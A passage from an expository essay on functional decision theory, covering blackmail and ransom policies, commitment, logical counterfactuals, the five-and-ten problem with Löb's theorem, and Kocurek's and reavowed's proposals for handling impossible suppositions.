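#### Agents who care only about themselves

The reply also assumes that the simulation cares about what happens to the real agent. Suppose instead that each cares only about what happens to herself. If she is the simulation, she gains nothing by saving the real agent $100, and if she is real, taking Left kills her. She should therefore take Right even if she is almost certainly the simulation.

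A reader of MacAskill's essay pointed out that updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness. It assigns utilities to complete histories of the world without marking which person in a history is "me", so in effect it makes an agent altruistic towards her copies. The reader thought this might be acceptable for an artificial agent, which need not have selfish values, but a problem for a theory of human choice, since people plausibly have them.

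Such people can disagree with their own earlier wishes even without a predictor. Suppose someone will become two copies, and one of them will choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two scoops for the other. Beforehand, she has an equal chance of becoming either copy. She expects one scoop on average if the copy who chooses is generous and half a scoop if it is selfish, so she wants it to be generous. Once she finds that she is the copy who chooses, she prefers the scoop for herself. Defenders of FDT say she should have bound herself in advance, and critics reply that she didn't.

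### Judging the policy

Many defenders of FDT reject the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs itself. They think an agent should follow the policy that is best given the beliefs she held before her observations, even when that means doing something she now knows will turn out badly.

MacAskill argues that this would lead people to ignore useful evidence. Suppose someone first thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. By her earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice, but she should obviously take hummus. A reader replied that the best policy by her earlier beliefs is "take whichever I turn out to like". If she was at first 60% confident of preferring avocado, always taking avocado gives her a 60% chance of getting the sandwich she prefers, while the flexible policy guarantees it. An updateless agent does use evidence, and she acts differently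 from an ordinary agent only when her response to one observation affects what happens in other situations.

Another reader described a bet in which this matters. A good predictor offers to pay the agent $2 if she calls a fair coin correctly, and asks her to pay $1 if she doesn't. He pays her winnings only if he forecasts that she would pay up after losing. If he is always right, an agent who would pay after losing gains $0.50 on average (0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1), and one who would refuse gains nothing. Once she has lost, however, paying is a certain loss of $1, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to refuse. It also requires the hitchhiker not to pay, unless she cares about the driver or her promise.

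Critics can accept these figures and still say that each agent should refuse when the time comes. MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to acts, characters and rules. An agent could then say that being the sort of person who pays is best, but that paying is the wrong act. Schwarz similarly thinks that how an agent got into a situation is generally irrelevant to what she should do in it.

Schwarz gives an example in which someone is being blackmailed by a very reliable predictor of her behaviour. She can pay $1 to avoid ruin, and she will never be in a similar situation again. He calls it "insane" to refuse, since she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

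A reader objected that FDT doesn't always recommend refusing. Suppose ruin is equivalent to losing $100,000, people who would pay always receive the threat, and people who would refuse receive it with probability *u*. Refusing costs *u* × $100,000 on average and paying costs $1, so an FDT agent refuses only if *u* is below one in 100,000. Schwarz accepts that the advice depends on the blackmailer's reliability, but he needs only one case where FDT recommends refusing. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

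### Treating the predictor as another player

*Pragmatic FDT* argues that Bomb is less puzzling if we treat it as a game with two players. To leave an informative note, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if she read it, though she may never read it. The paper compares him to a criminal who forecasts whether a company would pay a ransom before deciding whether to encrypt its data. Attacking a company that refuses to pay takes time and attracts police attention, so the criminal attacks only companies that he expects to pay.

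Suppose the ransom is $100, losing the data would cost $10,000, and the criminal mistakenly attacks one in a thousand companies that would refuse. A policy of refusing costs $10 on average, and a policy of paying costs about $100. A company that refuses will occasionally lose $10,000 when it could have paid $100, but this is an ordinary cost of a policy that discourages attacks.

The comparison makes FDT's advice more familiar, but game theorists have a similar dispute. Many require a strategy to be the best choice from every point in the game, including points the players are unlikely to reach. By that standard, refusing to pay after an attack is a mistake unless it deters future attacks. A real company may well face future attacks, whereas the agent in Bomb has no future predictors to deter. The writer accepts that the comparison doesn't settle which choice is rational, and says critics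 judge a single branch of the game while defenders judge the whole policy.

### Schwarz's procreation case

The same problem arises for the man in Schwarz's earlier example, who can already see that he exists and thinks that his father also followed FDT when deciding whether to have children.

Suppose a life without children is worth 10 to him, a miserable life with children 8, and never existing 0 (the numbers are invented). Let *c* be the probability that his father's choice would have matched his own function's output, and assume that otherwise his father would certainly have had him.

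- Have children: 8
- Have no children: (1 − *c*) × 10

FDT recommends that he have children if *c* is above 0.2. But he already exists, so he would get 10 instead of 8 by remaining childless. CDT and EDT both recommend remaining childless.

One reader argued that the father can't have faced quite the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on his decision. But the son could still have reason to believe their choices were the same.

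Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, calls the case unfair because it punishes people for following FDT rather than for what they decide. The father follows FDT whichever theory the son follows. Omnizoid, the critic in the debate, answered that followers of FDT could do better by switching to CDT and not having children. Heighn replied that the son was choosing whether to have children, not which theory to follow. Heighn's earlier essay compares families whose members all follow the same theory. Followers of FDT then have children and exist, while followers of CDT do neither.

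Heighn is right that the original comparison favours CDT, because a son who follows CDT benefits from a father who followed FDT and accepted a miserable life. But this doesn't help a son who follows FDT and already exists. He must still choose the life he likes less, for the sake of an outcome he knows has already happened.

### Calling it a commitment

A 2026 proposal keeps FDT's advice in these cases but stops calling it rational. It starts from the view, which almost everyone shares, that an agent should bind herself in advance not to pay a blackmailer who can predict her. She could therefore make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good for her to have committed to. Under the proposal, "commitment theory" studies what this commitment covers, and decision theory still studies which choices are rational.

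Once in town, a committed agent would pay the driver while admitting that she would be better off keeping the money. In Bomb, she would take Left out of loyalty to her earlier self, although she might desperately want to take Right. Critics could still hold that Left is irrational without FDT's defenders having to change their advice about how to behave. The proposal's author still thinks FDT's supporters are closer to the truth and that nobody can avoid the underlying metaphysical questions.

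The proposal depends on people being able to bind themselves to a resolution. Someone can resolve to get up early and then do it, but it is much less clear that she could make herself burn to death to keep one. The author calls this an empirical question.

The proposal also has a problem with timing. A causal decision theorist has reason to make a commitment only if it could affect a later prediction. If the predictor in Bomb made his forecast before the agent committed, her commitment can't cause him to leave the box empty. She would then have to commit for FDT's reasons, which the proposal was meant to avoid relying on. The author thinks this rarely matters for people, because hardly anyone has predicted them accurately enough before they made such a commitment. That may be true in ordinary life, but it doesn't help in a thought experiment that stipulates an accurate earlier forecast.

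### What a theory of logical counterfactuals could change

Some of these disagreements are about what depends on what. With a theory of logical counterfactuals, the son could work out whether his father's choice depends on his function's output, and the hitchhiker could work out how closely the driver's judgement would follow a change in her own output.

Such a theory might also answer a question that Schwarz raises about FDT's suppositions. If an agent supposes that her function returned something else for one problem, can she assume that its outputs for all other problems would stay the same? The calculation for the transparent boxes relied on that assumption, since it changed her output for "full" but not for "empty". If she can't assume this, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

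The dispute over Bomb would remain even if everyone agreed about these matters. Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, shows it a bomb, and misreads its answer once in 10²⁴ cases. Both sides can agree that the Left policy is better on average and that an agent who follows it after seeing a bomb will die. They can calculate this from an ordinary table of policies and probabilities, without supposing that a function returns something it doesn't. An agent following a version of EDT that chooses policies by her earlier beliefs would also take Left.

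A new theory of logical counterfactuals could reverse FDT's advice by requiring the agent to hold her observations fixed when she imagines a different output. She would then take Right in Bomb, but she would also refuse to pay the driver. An account of how computations depend on one another wouldn't tell us whether she should hold her observations fixed, because that is a question about what rationality requires.

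## Supposing that a function returns what it cannot return

An FDT agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem must also work out what would have happened if her decision function had returned "both boxes". But her function is a fixed mathematical object, so it could not have returned "both boxes", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 3159. Philosophers call a conditional a *counterpossible* if its "if" clause could not be true. A counterpossible about what a computation returns is a *logical counterfactual*. FDT uses these conditionals to rank acts, so it needs some of them to be true and others false.

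### The argument that FDT is incomplete

The difficulty can be put as an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's decision function is a fixed mathematical object.
2. What such an object returns for a given input is a matter of necessity. If it returns "one box", there is no possible world in which it returns "both boxes".
3. To evaluate an act, FDT supposes that the function returned that act. For every act but one, the supposition is impossible.
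4. No accepted account tells us what would follow from an impossible supposition.
5. FDT therefore doesn't yet tell an agent how good any act would be, except the one she in fact chooses.

The theory's founders largely accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". Soares and Levinstein say that FDT needs "a more worked out theory" of such conditionals to succeed. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compares the task to imagining how the world would look if a different number were the largest integer in the set {1, 2, 3}. If 2 were the largest, 3 might have left the set or become smaller than 2, and the supposition doesn't settle which.

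An agent using CDT also considers acts she won't perform. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a deterministic agent will take only one of its available acts. Any decision theory must therefore describe a world in which part of a deterministic system does something it doesn't actually do, and they wrote that a satisfactory theory of this "does not yet exist". But CDT's suppositions are at least consistent, since a misfiring nerve could have made the agent's hand move differently.

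Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider the problem fatal. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2) were false, although it may well be necessarily true. An FDT agent also has a narrower task than a mathematician, since she only needs to know how things like predictions would change if her own function returned something else.

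The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect. A mathematician who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true can assign a probability to each answer, but an FDT agent may already have worked out that she will take one box and must still evaluate taking both. MIRI therefore treats uncertainty about mathematics as a separate problem. Logical induction is a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to unproved conjectures, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate expected utility in an inconsistent scenario.

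### From a contradiction, anything follows

In ordinary logic, an impossible supposition has too many consequences. Suppose that the agent's function returns "one box", and that she wants to know what would be in the opaque box if it returned "both boxes". She could reason as follows:

1. My function returns "one box". This is a mathematical fact.
2. So either my function returns "one box" or the opaque box is full. An "either-or" statement is true if one of its parts is.
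3. Now suppose that my function returns "both boxes", and so doesn't return "one box".
4. The first part of the statement in step 2 is false on this supposition, so the second part must be true. The opaque box is full.

If she replaces "full" with "empty" in steps 2 and 4, the same reasoning shows that the box is empty. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Taking both boxes would then be worth $1,001,000 and also $1,000, so the agent couldn't compare that option with any other.

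Schwarz argues that mathematicians reason this way whenever they prove something by contradiction. For example, they suppose there is a largest prime number, derive an absurdity, and conclude that there isn't one. They accept anything that follows from the supposition, however absurd. If FDT's suppositions work like this, Schwarz says, the theory is "doomed", because it would also follow that the second box contains a round square.

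It isn't enough for the agent to forget the fact in step 1, because she could prove it again from her function's definition and elementary arithmetic by writing out the whole calculation. She would also have to give up part of the definition, part of arithmetic or part of logic, and the supposition doesn't determine which.

The usual philosophical accounts of counterfactuals have a similar problem for a different reason. On the view that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, "if A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* (2021) explains that if A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so C trivially holds in all of them, and every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent) is true.

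This result, which philosophers call *vacuism*, is hard to reconcile with how people talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with the methods geometers allow. It sounds true that if he had succeeded, he would be a famous mathematician, but not that he would have eliminated world hunger. Vacuists such as Timothy Williamson answer that both claims are true, and that the second seems false only because people judge it by a rule of thumb that usually works but fails here.

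If the vacuists are right, it is true that an agent would get $1,000 if her function returned "both boxes", and also true that she would get a billion. FDT then could not rank acts by which of these conditionals are true. Its supporters need a different account of counterpossibles or a way to avoid using them.

### The five-and-ten problem

The problem affects agents' choices as well as arguments about meaning. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but they show that a reasonable-looking program can end up taking the $5.

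The example consists of two programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

- The universe program pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 bill and $10 if it takes the $10 bill.
- The agent program spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

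If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

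Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that *P* is provable. An agent that searches for long enough will find a proof of it, unless it first finds some other proof in which *x* is greater than *y*.
2. In either case, its code makes it take the $5.
3. The universe program then pays $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
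4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
5. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent can prove this itself from the two programs' source code.
6. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5. The reasoning is circular but contains no logical error, so thinking for longer doesn't help. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never finds out what it is worth.

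The problem is in step 4. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true in the logician's sense simply because the agent doesn't take the $10, but choosing depends on a different sense of "if".

This agent doesn't follow FDT. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* explores proof search as a way to build a decision theory with counterpossibles, but MIRI describes proof-based agents as useful toy models, not as theories that anyone recommends following. The example shows that an agent can make no logical errors, know everything about its situation and still choose badly because it uses the wrong kind of conditional. The example involves no predictor or copy of the agent, so the problem doesn't depend on the unusual cases that FDT was designed for.

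#### Attempts to block the spurious proof

Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of a proof, whereas a real program must stop searching at some point. This difference does less to avoid the problem than it seems to, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

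The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out the proof in symbols and questions whether it is valid. The step from "*P* is provable" to "the agent takes the $5" most needs defending. For the program above, this step follows from the code, which makes the agent take the $5 as soon as it finds a suitable proof. It wouldn't follow for a program that took whichever bill came out ahead in the first proof it found, since that program might first find a proof that the $10 is better.

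Demski and Garrabrant consider a program of that kind. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because proving what each bill pays is very easy in such a simple universe. But suppose the universe program is replaced with one that pays the same amounts after a long and complicated calculation. A valid proof of what each bill pays now has to follow the calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it. The spurious proof may then be the shortest, in which case the agent takes the $5 again.

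One could also change the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to three standard assumptions about belief and the ability to form self-referential sentences. The assumptions are roughly that an agent believes every theorem of its logic, believes B whenever it believes both A and "if A then B", and believes that it has the beliefs it has. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the theorem while keeping a defensible model of knowledge and belief. Such a logic might stop the agent from reaching step 6, but it wouldn't by itself provide a better reading of "if". An agent that learned in some other way that it would take the $5 could still infer that it would get $0 if it took the $10.

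Uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that is only 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason the same way about that 95%. An agent may also be unsure of its own act because its hardware could fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it will take the $10 only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent then loses $20 through other mistakes. Given that it takes the $10, it should expect to end up with $10 − $20 = −$10, so it takes the $5. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar agent that would pay a lot to be reset if it learned that it had made the best choice.

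The agent could instead act at random now and then, and learn from experience that the $10 bill is worth $10. This works better, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that doing something unpredictably can have different results from doing it as a rule. Suppose that an interviewer who can read an applicant's source code is hiring a security guard. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may not think a single lapse worth punishing, so the applicant may gain by stealing at random, but it would not be hired if its policy were to steal.

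People don't seem to get stuck like this. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 might say she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is odd but harmless, because she still sees that the $5 is worse. Demski and Garrabrant think human decision-making must involve something we don't yet understand, since the formal agents they try to write down keep running into the problem.

### Whether the supposition has to be impossible

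Kocurek, a causal decision theorist who grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument, thinks both critics and supporters have exaggerated the problem. He first disputes the claim that FDT requires impossible suppositions.

"Eight" and "the number of planets" refer to the same number. There could have been nine planets, but eight could not have been nine. "Eight" is a *rigid* term because it refers to the same thing in every possible world. "The number of planets" is non-rigid, since the number it refers to depends on how many planets a world contains.

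"My decision function" can be read in either way:

| Reading | What "my decision function" refers to | "My decision function returned 'both boxes'" |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The function the agent actually uses, in every world | Impossible if that function returns "one box" |
| Non-rigid | Whatever function she uses in each world | Possible, since she could have used another function |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the rigid reading. On the non-rigid reading, the agent imagines an ordinary possible world in which she reasons by a different function that returns "both boxes". The predictor in that world would have modelled that function, so he would probably have left the opaque box empty. The expected payoffs are the same as before, and she has supposed nothing contradictory.

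Kocurek argues that this reading gives FDT's supporters the verdicts they want in the cases he considers. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and stays in Damascus when Death is coming for her. She smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because using a different function wouldn't have changed whether she was born with the lesion.

He also thinks the non-rigid reading suits people better, because most can't tell by introspection which function they use. If someone isn't sure that her choices come from a particular function, she has little reason to ask what would happen if that function returned something else. Her calculation should reflect her uncertainty about which function is hers.

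Schwarz had made a similar suggestion. He asked why the agent shouldn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Possible agents of that kind exist, whether or not they follow FDT. He guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had some reason to hold fixed the agent's knowledge that she follows FDT, but complained that they don't give it.

#### Distant twins and fathers

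One possible reason concerns copies that have no causal connection with the agent. Suppose a technician made the agent's twin by copying her yesterday. If she had been using a different function when she was copied, the twin would have been using it too, so the non-rigid reading still recommends cooperating in their prisoner's dilemma. But suppose the twin evolved independently on the other side of the universe and happens to use the same function. Which function the agent uses is then a separate fact from which function the twin uses, so if she imagines using a different one, she has no reason to imagine that the twin does too.

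She then treats the twin's choice as fixed, as a follower of CDT would, and defects. On the rigid reading, she and the twin depend on one function, and she cooperates. She could suppose instead that both used a different function, but she would need a reason to change both together, and FDT was meant to supply that reason.

The same feature can count in favour of the non-rigid reading. In Schwarz's procreation case, a son who supposes that he is the kind of agent who remains childless doesn't have to suppose that his father was, so he can remain childless without supposing that he himself never existed. The two readings lead to different advice in cases like these. The non-rigid reading resembles function replacement, which models an alternative choice by putting a different function in the agent's place.

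### Agents who are certain of their own code

Kocurek allows that the non-rigid reading may not help every agent. Let *f* be the function that an agent actually uses, and let *F* stand for "whatever function I use". He identifies a condition, Counterfactual Robustness, under which the two readings amount to the same thing. In adapted notation, with P(… || …) for the probability of the first statement on the supposition of the second, it is:

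P(*F* = *f* || *F* returns *a*) = P(*F* = *f* || *f* returns *a*) = 1

An agent who meets the condition remains certain that she uses *f*, whichever act she supposes her function returned. The readings then collapse into one:

1. Suppose that *F* returns *a*. She is certain that *F* is *f*, so *f* returns *a*.
2. Suppose that *f* returns *a*. She is certain that *F* is *f*, so *F* returns *a*.
3. Each supposition guarantees the other, so they have the same consequences.

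Step 3 relies on some assumptions about how suppositions work, which Kocurek considers modest in this setting. As a result, the agent can't turn to a possible world in which she uses another function, because she has ruled them all out.

Few people meet the condition. Kocurek suggests that someone might meet it after years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or that a decision theorist might be so convinced by a theory that she was certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. Artificial agents that can read their own source code are more likely to meet it. He also notes that supporters often discuss what "FDT" recommends rather than what an agent's own function recommends, as if they had in mind agents who know that they follow FDT.

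Being certain of one's code isn't quite enough, however. Someone who is certain she is in London can still imagine being in Paris. Similarly, a program that has read its own source code can suppose it was running other code. Counterfactual Robustness adds that the program keeps its actual code in place while supposing a different output, which certainty alone doesn't require.

The philosopher Daniel Nolan has proposed that, roughly, every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, so we should imagine an impossible world only if no possible world would make our supposition true. Kocurek says that Counterfactual Robustness violates this principle. An agent who followed Nolan's principle would imagine having different code before she imagined different mathematics.

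A program that supposes its code is different must still decide what else to change. If the predictor has a printout of the code, the printout must be different too. The programmer may have typed something else, perhaps because she wanted something else. It is hard to decide how much of the past should change with the present, but these suppositions concern possible worlds and don't lead to explosion. For a supporter of FDT, the distant twin is a stronger reason to keep the code fixed than the program's certainty about itself.

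### Three accounts of impossible suppositions

Kocurek objects, second, to the claim that nobody has an account of counterpossibles. He divides the existing accounts into three families, which use impossible worlds, graphs and shifts in interpretation respectively. Each stops an impossible supposition from implying everything.

#### Impossible worlds

The simplest change to the Lewis-Stalnaker view is to add impossible worlds. A counterfactual is then true if its consequent holds in all the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, whether or not those worlds are possible. Many philosophers treat an impossible world as just a set of sentences, so accepting one doesn't commit them to much. Yudkowsky and Soares view the scenarios an FDT agent considers similarly, comparing them to notes on scratch paper.

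If the agent's function returns "one box", there are many impossible worlds in which it returns "both boxes". In some of them the predictor foresaw this and the opaque box is empty. In others the box is full, and in others it contains a round square. Such worlds can be described by sets of sentences that include "the function returns 'both boxes'" but leave out most of what logically follows from it. If the worlds with an empty box are the closest, then it is true that the box would probably be empty if the function returned "both boxes", and false that it would contain a round square.

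But the account has to explain why those worlds are the closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as an open question, along with whether an impossible world can ever be closer than a possible one and which rules of reasoning about counterfactuals would still hold. Someone who already knows that the prediction depends on the agent's function can order the worlds to match, but an FDT agent needs the account in order to find out whether the prediction depends on her function.

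Philosophers who accept that some counterpossibles are false also disagree about what follows from suppositions that contradict logic, such as that it is both raining and not raining. Some say that everything follows from them. Others deny this, but critics reply that almost every principle about counterfactuals would then have an exception.

#### Graphs with nodes for necessary facts

Accounts in the second family extend causal graphs to facts that couldn't have been otherwise. A graph might have a node for the value of 6288 + 1048, with arrows to the displays in Paris and Tokyo. Setting that node to 3159 changes both displays. This produces no contradiction, because intervening doesn't involve deriving what follows from the new value and the rest of arithmetic.

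The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT works this way. They would have preferred an operator that could take any logical sentence and produce the scenario in which it is true. One could then ask, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They say it isn't clear how to define such an operator, so they ask for a graph instead. The graph prevents explosion, but someone has to decide where its arrows go. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether 6289 + 1047 would also be 3159 if 6288 + 1048 were.

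#### Shifted interpretations

The third family includes Kocurek's own proposal, which he developed partly with Ethan Jerzak. On their view, someone who supposes something impossible changes what her words mean, and the sentence then describes something possible.

A false sum shows how many interpretations there can be. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog essay about FDT, lists several ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336:

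- The words keep their meanings and the usual laws of arithmetic still hold. Subtracting 1048 and then 6288 from both sides shows that 0 isn't equal to 0, and so no number is equal to itself.
- "+" means addition with an exception for this one pair of numbers. Then (6288 + 1047) + 1 is still 7336 but 6288 + (1047 + 1) isn't, so the way one groups the numbers matters.
- "+" means something else entirely, such as subtraction.
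- "1048" refers to another number.
- Digits to the right of the equals sign are in base 16, where "7336" stands for 29,494.

Only the literal reading leads to a contradiction. An agent who supposes that FDT returned "both boxes" faces a similar choice. She might imagine the same procedure with a single exception, a procedure that differs throughout, or another theory with the same name. Which one she imagines can affect what she should do. The earlier calculation for the transparent boxes is reasonable if she imagines a single exception, but a procedure that differs throughout might also change what she would do on seeing an empty box.

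An FDT agent needs the prediction to change as well as the meaning of a phrase, and a change of meaning alone doesn't achieve that. If "dozen" meant ten, a dozen eggs would be ten eggs, but the cartons in the shops would still hold twelve. Likewise, if "+" meant something else, calculators would still display what their circuits made them display. Kocurek's method allows the prediction to change because the agent considers an interpretation and a world together. She looks for pairs in which her supposition is true and checks what else is true in them. In one such pair, the function returns "both boxes" and the predictor foresaw it.

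Other pairs have the same function and a predictor who forecast "one box". Kocurek says that only some pairs are reasonable and that the context determines which. He concedes that the problem of counterpossibles "lingers" in this form. But he thinks the method at least gives people a way to start on it, since they are already good at considering other interpretations of their words.

Kocurek and Jerzak have also shown that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, shifted interpretations and impossible worlds lead to the same logic. This makes shifted interpretations attractive to anyone who dislikes impossible worlds, but it also means that an FDT agent can't choose between the two approaches on logical grounds alone. Kocurek doubts that a single ordering of worlds or a single graph will work for every case. He suggests tailoring them to particular applications, perhaps by having artificial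 agents learn which ones work best.

### Whether the probabilities still add up

To calculate expected utility, an FDT agent has to assign probabilities to outcomes on each supposition, so a list of true conditionals is not enough. Schwarz doubts that the assigned values would still obey the rules of probability.

Suppose she imagines her function returning "both boxes" but remains certain of elementary arithmetic. She can hardly give up that certainty, since an agent unsure whether 0 = 1 can't calculate anything. But arithmetic implies that her function doesn't return "both boxes". She is therefore certain of arithmetic and also certain that something it implies is false, which the laws of probability forbid.

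Kocurek gives a simpler version. Someone who supposes that A is both true and false should give "A" and "not A" a probability of 1 each. These add up to 2, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. If an FDT agent were certain both that the opaque box was full and that it was empty, the terms in her expected payoff for taking both boxes would add up to $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than she could get from any outcome.

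Kocurek answers by distinguishing two uses of "not". The agent uses a word for negation in her own thinking, and that word may not follow the usual logical rules in an impossible scenario. The "not" that a theorist uses to describe her beliefs always follows those rules, and the laws of probability only have to hold for the theorist's "not". Kocurek makes the same point about intuitionists, logicians who don't accept "A or not A" for every statement A. We can describe their beliefs with ordinary probabilities if we keep our own "or" and "not" separate from theirs.

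Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent divides her confidence among four kinds of scenario:

| Sentences that hold in the scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| "The box is full" only | 0.5 |
| "The box is not full" only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 |

The probability of "the box is full" is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the probability of "the box is not full" is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. These add up to 1.2. But the theorist's negation of "the box is full" covers every scenario in which that sentence doesn't hold. Those scenarios have a total probability of 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, so the probabilities of the sentence and this negation add up to 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, as they should.

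This answers the charge that an impossible supposition must break the laws of probability. But the agent still needs a utility for each scenario. In Newcomb's problem, if she takes both boxes when the opaque one is both full and not full, it isn't clear whether she gets $1,001,000 or $1,000. She can avoid the question by giving such scenarios no weight. On the supposition that her function returns "both boxes", she would then assign 0.99 to "not full" and 0.01 to "full", which gives the usual expected payoff of $11,000. Those numbers are consistent with Kocurek's distinction, but it gives her no reason to use them instead of others.

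Schwarz also raised the issue because Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by James Joyce applies to FDT. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will maximise expected utility. One condition is that the agent's probabilities remain coherent under a supposition, and Kocurek's answer may help with that. Schwarz thinks that FDT also violates another condition, because supposing that FDT recommends an act doesn't always mean supposing that the agent performs it, as the hitchhiker's case illustrates. Changing how we read "not" doesn't remove that difficulty.

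### Discarding suppositions that lead to contradictions

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes using explosion to test suppositions. If an agent supposes that her function returned something it doesn't return, she can prove anything, including that 0 = 1. If her mathematics is consistent, she can't do this by supposing the function's actual output. She could therefore discard every "contaminated" supposition and take the action that remains. The author calls the idea speculative and thinks it probably won't work. No program can determine, for every set of assumptions, whether a contradiction follows, and an agent who has searched for a million steps without finding one can't infer that there is none. Gödel also showed that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, though the author hopes that FDT is limited enough in scope for an outside proof to exist.

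Even a perfect test would find the act that the agent's function returns, which may not be the best one. For example, a program that takes the $5 would correctly reject the supposition that it takes the $10.

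## Editing a simulated world instead of supposing a contradiction

*Function replacement* resembles Kocurek's non-rigid reading of "my decision function", since the agent imagines a different function in place of her own. Its supporters say the agent edits a model of the world by replacing one function with another, then works out what happens. No mathematical fact has to change, but she must decide how much of the model to edit.

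### FDT-prime

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a version of this idea, which they call FDT′ (FDT-prime), and rejected it. An agent who follows FDT′ works out how much utility she would get if she made her decisions with each of a set of candidate functions, then takes the action that the best one outputs. Her actual function, *d*, carries out this search and isn't among the candidates.

Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem with two candidates, "take one box" and "take both boxes". The predictor studied *d*, so his forecast stays the same whichever candidate she imagines using. The both-box function is then worth $1,000 more, as in CDT's calculation, so she takes both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time will usually have foreseen this, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.01. The one-box candidate is therefore worth $10,000 and the both-box candidate $11,000.

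To get FDT's answer, she has to let the forecast change with the function, which makes the one-box function worth $990,000 and the both-box function worth $11,000. But the predictor forecasts *d*, so she must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* makes the forecasts that would be right if *d* behaved like the candidate function. Yudkowsky and Soares say this leads back to the original problem, because she again needs to know what would follow if *d* returned something it doesn't return.

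### Replacing the function everywhere

reavowed, a software developer who trained as a mathematician, answered this objection in *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, a forum post that asks for comments on an unfinished theory. The objection assumes that *d* is still somewhere in the imagined world for predictors to study. The proposal is to remove it altogether.

In adapted notation, the agent has a world-model *W*, which contains everything she believes, including a description of herself. She also has a decision function *f*, which takes a world-model and returns an act. For each act *a*, she constructs two things together:

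- *f*ₐ is a substitute function. It returns *a* when its input is the edited world-model *W*ₐ, and otherwise does whatever *f* would do.
- *W*ₐ is an edited world-model. It is the same as *W*, except that *f*ₐ stands wherever *f* stood.

Each definition refers to the other, which reavowed expects to handle with a technique like those that let a program refer to its own code. The agent then scores each edited world with her utility function, and *f* returns the act whose world scores highest.

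The agent's decision procedure replaces *f* only in her model of the world. In Newcomb's problem, that model contains *f* in her own head and in whatever the predictor examined. When she considers taking both boxes, she replaces *f* in each place with a substitute that returns "both boxes". The imagined predictor then studies the substitute and will probably forecast its output correctly, so she doesn't have to suppose that he studies *f* and reaches a false conclusion about it.

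She also doesn't have to assume that the substitute returns "both boxes", since she can see this from its definition. If she later proves that *f* returns "one box", the proof implies nothing about the substitute, so it can't produce the kind of spurious reasoning found in the five-and-ten problem.

### The procedure, and two prisoners

An agent who could simulate the whole world still could not decide what to do by running the simulation unedited and watching what she does. A reader of reavowed's post explained that her simulated self would run the same simulation to decide, and so would the self inside that one, so the calculation would never end.

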